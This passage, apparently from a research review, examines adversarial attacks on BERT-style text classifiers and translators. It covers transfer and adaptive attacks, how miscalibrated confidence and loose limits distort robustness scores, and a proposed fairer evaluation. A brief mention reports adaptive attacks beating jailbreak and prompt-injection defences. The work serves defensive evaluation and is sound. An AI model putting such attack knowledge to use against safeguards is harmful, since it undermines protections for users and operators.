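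The usual explanation for such incomplete protection is that the attack changes text in ways the model did not see in training. A classifier trained to ignore typos may still fail when words are replaced with synonyms. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes adversarial training as sensitive to the type of examples used, and reports that translators became more robust when trained on several types of noise together. A2T showed a similar limit in classifiers, protecting them well against its own attack but often hardly at all against others.

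A mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing could explain much of the SEP-Attack result, depending on which version of HotFlip Liu and colleagues used. They don't specify, and the CEMA paper lists HotFlip as an attack on characters, while the VDBA paper describes it as replacing whole words. If they trained BERT on altered characters, SEP-Attack's synonyms were a new kind of change. But that training should have helped against DeepWordBug, which also alters characters, and DeepWordBug's success rate rose on both datasets. If they trained BERT on replaced words, DeepWordBug's altered characters were the new kind of change, which would explain its result, but SEP-Attack's remaining success needs another explanation.

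The VDBA test is the best evidence that mismatch in the kind of change isn't the only cause. Each VDBA example comes from one of the five attacks used in training, so it contains no unfamiliar kind of edit, yet the attack kept nearly half of its original success. The VDBA examples may still have changed different words from the defender's training examples, which presumably exploited BERT's own weaknesses. VDBA instead chose its replacements on substitute models and picked one example from up to 40 candidates.

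Training may also simply have covered too few of the possible changes. Si and colleagues tested this with a method that adds many artificial examples between the real ones. Using vectors from inside the model, it mixes two training texts and their labels:

x̂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and ŷ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

With λ = 0.7, mixing a positive review with a negative one gives an example labelled 70% positive and 30% negative. Either review can be an original or an adversarial example.

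Si and colleagues made the training examples with the same attack they used for testing, so there was no mismatch in method. Under TextFooler, ordinary RoBERTa scored 25.5% on AG News. Training on adversarial examples alone raised this to 44.6%, and adding mixed examples raised it to 56.3%. On IMDB, the three figures were 6.4%, 12.5% and 51.8%. Ordinary adversarial training helped much more on short articles than on long reviews, as it did against SEP-Attack, but the wider coverage from mixed examples greatly improved the score on reviews. These attackers could query the defended model, so the figures don't measure how well mixing works against transferred examples.

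A few further tests on the HotFlip-trained BERT would separate the two explanations:

- **Familiar changes on new texts.** The researchers could run HotFlip on a substitute and submit the results to the trained BERT. If these examples mostly failed while SEP-Attack's succeeded, mismatch would be the main problem. If both succeeded, the training would not have worked even for the changes it covered. HotFlip is not among the nine attacks in the published test.
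- **More of the same examples.** If SEP-Attack's success kept falling as the number of HotFlip examples grew, the original training was too small. If it levelled off, more examples of that kind would not help.
- **The same number of different examples.** Replacing half of the HotFlip examples with synonym examples would show the effect of variety without adding training data.

The second test should also include new adversarial examples generated throughout training, since Ivgi and Berant found that these made models much more robust than examples generated once. A defender could also train on examples transferred from several other models, a method called ensemble adversarial training, which researchers developed for images. It matches the threat closely, because SEP-Attack also prepares its texts on several models. None of the tests of SEP-Attack, VDBA or CEMA includes ensemble adversarial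 training.

### No comparable test for translators

All these results concern classifiers. Nobody seems to have published a test of an adversarially trained translator on examples generated using a different translator, although researchers have studied the attack and the defence separately.

Adversarial examples carry over between ordinary translators. Sadrizadeh and colleagues used examples made on Marian to attack mBART50, a larger multilingual model. With a few queries to mBART50, this worked better than a direct attack with full access to the model. The examples also carried over to translators with the same source language but a different target language. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) used the same pair of models. Its attack uses Marian to find the most promising replacement words, samples 100 altered versions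 of a sentence and tries them on mBART50. It did almost as much damage as an attack with full access.

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, used adversarial training to make a character-level translator significantly more robust, which took three times as long as ordinary training. They found that attacks with full access to the translator were much stronger than attacks without it, but they did not set out to study transfer from a substitute model. *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* (2023) studies whether robustness transfers between languages. It adds noise to the training data for one language pair and tests whether translation between other languages becomes more robust too. The training and test texts contain the same kinds of noise, and no substitute model is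 involved.

The missing experiment needs only existing tools. Researchers could train Marian on altered sentences paired with correct translations, then craft new adversarial examples against mBART50. They could give these examples to both the trained and ordinary versions of Marian and score the output against human reference translations. Using both typos and synonyms would show whether translators have the same trouble with unfamiliar changes.

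## Why a defence can look stronger or weaker than it is

The tests on IMDB reviews suggest that a query limit can make a classifier look more robust than it is, and that altered texts which have lost their meaning can make it look less robust. Published scores contain errors in both directions, some large enough to reverse a conclusion about a defence.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

Researchers often test a defence on adversarial texts made for the undefended model. This measures how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't expect it. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account.

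Round-trip translation looked much stronger against existing attacks than against attacks adapted to it. Bhandari and Chen found that it undid 66% of existing adversarial film reviews, by a generous count. When they adapted three of the attacks to allow for translation, the attacks kept 69–75% of their original successes on the film reviews and 60–71% on Yelp, so the defence stopped only between a quarter and two fifths of them. Keeping the choice of language secret would help only a little. TextFooler examples prepared for two languages still worked 67–74% of the time after translation through a third language, compared with about half for ordinary TextFooler examples.

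These adaptive figures may make the defence look somewhat weaker than it is. For its attacks to survive translation, TextFooler had to change 56% of the words in the Yelp reviews instead of 41%. A review with more than half its words replaced may well have lost its meaning.

For language models more generally, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks overcame twelve defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in text. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

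Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always help. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) made random changes to each text, such as adding adverbs or replacing words with synonyms. One round of changes undid more than half of the adversarial examples, and an attack that allowed for the randomness did little better than one that didn't. However, the researchers borrowed their adaptive method from work on images, and one designed for text might do better.

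A transfer-based attacker can't study the defended system but can guess that it contains a rewriter and prepare for one. The attacker apparently did not prepare for one in the published tests of rewriting against CEMA, VDBA and TDOA, so the results show how well rewriting works against an attacker who expects no defence.

### Confidence scores that mislead the attack

Many query-based attacks look for replacements that lower the classifier's confidence in its current label. If the confidence hardly changes, the search fails, even when the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

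A classifier first computes a raw score l for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σⱼ exp(l_j / T).

T is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. In an invented example, a review has a raw score of 3 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", and replacing a word with a synonym lowers the "negative" score to 2. At T = 1, the probability of "negative" falls from 95% to 88%, so the attacker can tell that the synonym helped. At T = 0.1, the probability is above 99.9999% both before and after the replacement. At T = 1,000, it falls from 50.08% to 50.05%. The label is "negative" at every temperature, because "negative" always has the higher score.

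Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They used DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, and the short film reviews in MR. They ran each attack twice, first with the classifier's own probabilities and then with probabilities rescaled to more realistic levels. Both times, they tested the resulting texts on the unchanged classifier. The table gives its accuracy under attack.

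| Classifier | TextFooler | TextFooler, rescaled | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary, with a low temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| DDi-AT adversarial training | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

The second classifier is the first with a different temperature. It gives every text the same label as the first does, so it can't be any more robust, yet its accuracy under TextFooler tripled. On AG News, changing the temperature raised accuracy under attack from 31.6% to 84.8%, which would look like an excellent defence.

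The last two rows show that this can happen by accident. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training that shifts word vectors. Its normalisation step scales every gradient to the same length, which made the classifier almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. Adding that step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, produced most of the apparent gain.

Raina and colleagues also found a smaller gain that remained after rescaling. Training at a temperature of 200 raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, but lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point.

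Counting votes can make a defence look stronger than it is by hiding information from the attacker. SAFER, one of the defences that Li and colleagues tested, classifies many copies of a text, each with random synonyms swapped in. Its accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% when they averaged the copies' raw scores and 78.6% when each copy voted for a label. Accuracy on unattacked text was the same with both methods. Most copies vote the same way, so a single word replacement rarely changes the count and the attacker learns little from it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the scores when comparing defences.

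This problem should largely not affect a transfer-based attack, because the attacker uses the probabilities of a substitute model. Raina and colleagues tested this by generating adversarial examples against the ordinary DeBERTa and running the DDi-AT classifier on them. Its accuracy was 52.5% on TextFooler's examples and 48.5% on DeepWordBug's, far above the 18.4% and 22.9% under the rescaled direct attacks.

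This result doesn't show that DDi-AT protects against transferred examples, because many examples fail on any model other than the one they were made for. Si and colleagues found that newly trained copies of an ordinary BERT scored about 45% on TextFooler examples made for another copy. To isolate the effect of DDi-AT, the researchers would have needed to test the same examples on a second ordinary DeBERTa, and they report no such test.

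DeepWordBug's transferred examples did more damage to the DDi-AT classifier than the tool's direct attack, which left accuracy at 66.7%. An attacker who can query the target has more information and should do at least as well as one who can't. If the direct attack does worse, something is probably disrupting its search.

### Different limits on the attacker

By 2021, researchers were testing defences under such different limits on attacks that their results were hard to compare. Li and colleagues tested eleven defences under the same limits. They set limits on similarity, queries and changed words, and allowed at most 50 candidate replacements per word because longer lists contain worse synonyms.

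They also gave the attacker and the defender different synonym lists. Some earlier researchers had used one list for both, so the classifier had trained on the replacements the attacker would use. The table shows how much sharing a list helped three defences on AG News under TextFooler. DNE and ASCC train the classifier on blends of a word's vector and its synonyms' vectors.

| Defence | Separate lists | Shared list |
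|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

A real attacker chooses their own synonyms, so the lower figures are more realistic. Even those figures may be too high, because the attacker's and defender's lists overlapped. For words in both lists, the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

Under these rules, the best defence against TextFooler was a version of FreeLB with no limit on the size of the shifts. It scored 51.5%, beating several methods published years after FreeLB. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest, because every defence in it protected a BERT classifier.

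Differences in limits also distort comparisons between attacks. The original TextFooler paper reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm. But TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity to the original as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran both search methods under TextFooler's limits, and the genetic algorithm succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1%). A defence can therefore look weak just because it was tested against an attack with loose limits.

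### Successful attacks that changed the meaning

Some attacks count as successful even though many readers would agree with the new label. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed a film's description from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. In another, "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike", and the label changed from positive to negative.

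To check how common this was, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one, next to its original, to ten crowdworkers. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers considered acceptable.

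They then tightened TextFooler's limits until raters agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The new limits required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the original and altered texts. They also added a grammar checker. With these changes, the attack's success rate on BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR.

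Some of the attack successes lost under strict limits may have been valid, because those limits also exclude good replacements that score badly. A larger study also shows that a text can lose some of its meaning and still keep its label.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge over 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks that replace words. All the altered reviews had fooled a DistilBERT classifier. Each participant first saw ten reviews, one at a time, five of them altered, and said whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. The table gives the results for five of the attacks.

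| Texts | People gave the original label | People suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

People did hardly better than guessing on BAE's texts, so a classifier that changes its label on one often hasn't made a clear mistake. VDBA takes some of its candidates from BAE and PSO, so its success rates especially need a human check. TextFooler's texts kept their sentiment almost as well as unaltered ones, so they are mostly fair tests of a sentiment classifier. But the ratings collected by Morris and colleagues suggest they would be poor tests of a translator, which also has to preserve details.

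Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that 28% of the altered texts had changed class for human readers, but people also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 points of the 28%. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a similar gap from a check of 100 successful attacks. People judged the sentiment to be the same after the synonym swap in 71% of the attacked sentences, compared with 85% when the same swap was made in the original sentences.

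Invalid examples can also make a defence look too strong. Suppose a defended classifier changes its label on 30 of 100 altered texts and keeps it on 70. Reviewers find that the new label is correct for 10 of the 30, and that 5 of the 70 have changed meaning, so the old label is now wrong. The classifier has made 25 mistakes, not 30. Checking only the 30 successful attacks would give a count of 20, because it would miss the 5 mistakes among the texts whose label stayed the same.

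### Why a high similarity score is not enough

Most attacks rely on a similarity score to keep the meaning intact, with a threshold such as 0.8 for CEMA. A simplified encoder shows why this is weak evidence. Suppose it adds up one vector for each word, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. If an attack replaces k of a text's n words with new ones, the cosine similarity is

(n − k) / n.

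Changing one word in a ten-word review gives a score of 0.9, whether "good" becomes "fine" or "awful". In a 44-word news article, the attacker could replace eight words with any others and still score 0.82.

Real encoders are more sophisticated, but Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that these encoders behave in much the same way. They took news articles that TextFooler had attacked and replaced the words it had changed with other words. When they substituted up to ten random common words, the average similarity stayed roughly above 0.80. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders have not been trained to distinguish texts that share nearly all their words.

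Synonym lists have a related weakness, because most words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to praise, but a list may also offer "urge", which fits a different sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news articles. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, and 75.4% matched another of its senses. They used software to identify the senses, so these shares are approximate. A wrong sense also doesn't always change the label.

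*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that crowdworkers tended to disagree that replacements for single words preserved the meaning. This was true for every attack in the study, whether or not the crowdworkers saw the surrounding text.

### Whether odd-sounding texts should count

An altered text can keep its meaning and still read strangely. Wang, Bao and colleagues trained a detector that caught most altered texts, including ones from attacks it had not been trained on. When they required the attacks to produce texts that the detector classified as normal, success rates fell sharply. They conclude that language models are more robust than the attack papers suggest.

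That conclusion holds only where odd wording would defeat the attacker's purpose. A fraudulent email in strange English may fail to convince anyone. But if a filter lets through a clumsy comment that is still abusive, readers will see the abuse, so a fair score should count that comment as a failure of the filter.

The same experiment is better evidence for using a detector as a defence, because the restricted attacks were in effect adaptive attacks on the detector and they mostly failed. A current language model might reword text more naturally than these older attacks, which changed words or letters or used earlier paraphrasing systems.

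### A fairer test

A test that avoids these errors would compare the same target model with and without the defence, as follows:

1. The researchers fix the limits before the test: the minimum similarity, the share of words an attacker may change, and the number of tries. The limits are the same for every defence, and the defender doesn't have the attacker's synonym list.
2. They attack the defended model in three ways: with examples made on a substitute without regard to the defence, with examples made on a substitute that has its own copy of the defence, and with direct queries. The direct attacks include one with rescaled probabilities and one that uses only labels.
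3. Several people label every original and altered text without knowing which is which. A changed label counts as an error only if it differs from the label that people give the altered text. For translators, people judge whether the source has kept its meaning, and new reference translations replace any that no longer fit.
4. The researchers also run the unattacked texts through the defence, to measure the label changes that it causes by itself.
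5. They report success after one try and after ten, so that an attack with more tries doesn't look stronger for that reason alone.
6. They give a confidence interval for every rate.

The last step matters most for small samples. Liu and colleagues tested SEP-Attack on the commercial sentiment classifiers of Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud with 100 Yelp reviews, and report success rates of 64.1% and 75.3%. They count only reviews that the service first classified correctly, and the percentages fit 59 out of 92 for Alibaba and 73 out of 97 for Google. An approximate 95% interval for a rate p measured on n texts is

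p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For Alibaba, the square root is √(0.641 × 0.359/92) = 0.050, so the interval is 64.1% ± 9.8 points, or 54% to 74%. For Google it is 67% to 84%. The intervals overlap considerably, and the data don't establish that Google's service is easier to fool.

SEP-Attack clearly beat the other attacks on Google, where the next best reached 37.1%. On Alibaba, LeapAttack fooled the service on 55 reviews (59.8%), only four fewer than SEP-Attack. In the best case for SEP-Attack, it succeeded on those same 55 reviews and four more. If the two attacks were equally good, all four extra successes would still go to one or the other by chance one time in eight.

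Small samples would also hide the effect of many defences. If an attack succeeds on 64% of texts without a defence, and researchers test the defended model on a separate sample, a test with 100 texts in each group can detect a fall of about 20 points four times out of five. With 1,000 texts in each group, it can detect a fall of about 6 points equally often. The warning prompt lowered TDOA's success by 3.5 to 6.8 points, so a test with 100 texts in each group could easily have missed this effect. Using the same texts for both conditions usually makes the comparison more precise.

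These intervals account only for the choice of texts, but the results of adversarial training also vary from one training run to the next. Morris and colleagues trained five BERT classifiers on each version of their data, changing only the random seed, and the robustness of the adversarially trained ones varied widely. Averaged over the five, training on TextFooler's examples made no significant difference. The original TextFooler paper reported a gain, which Morris and colleagues suggest may have come from a single lucky run.
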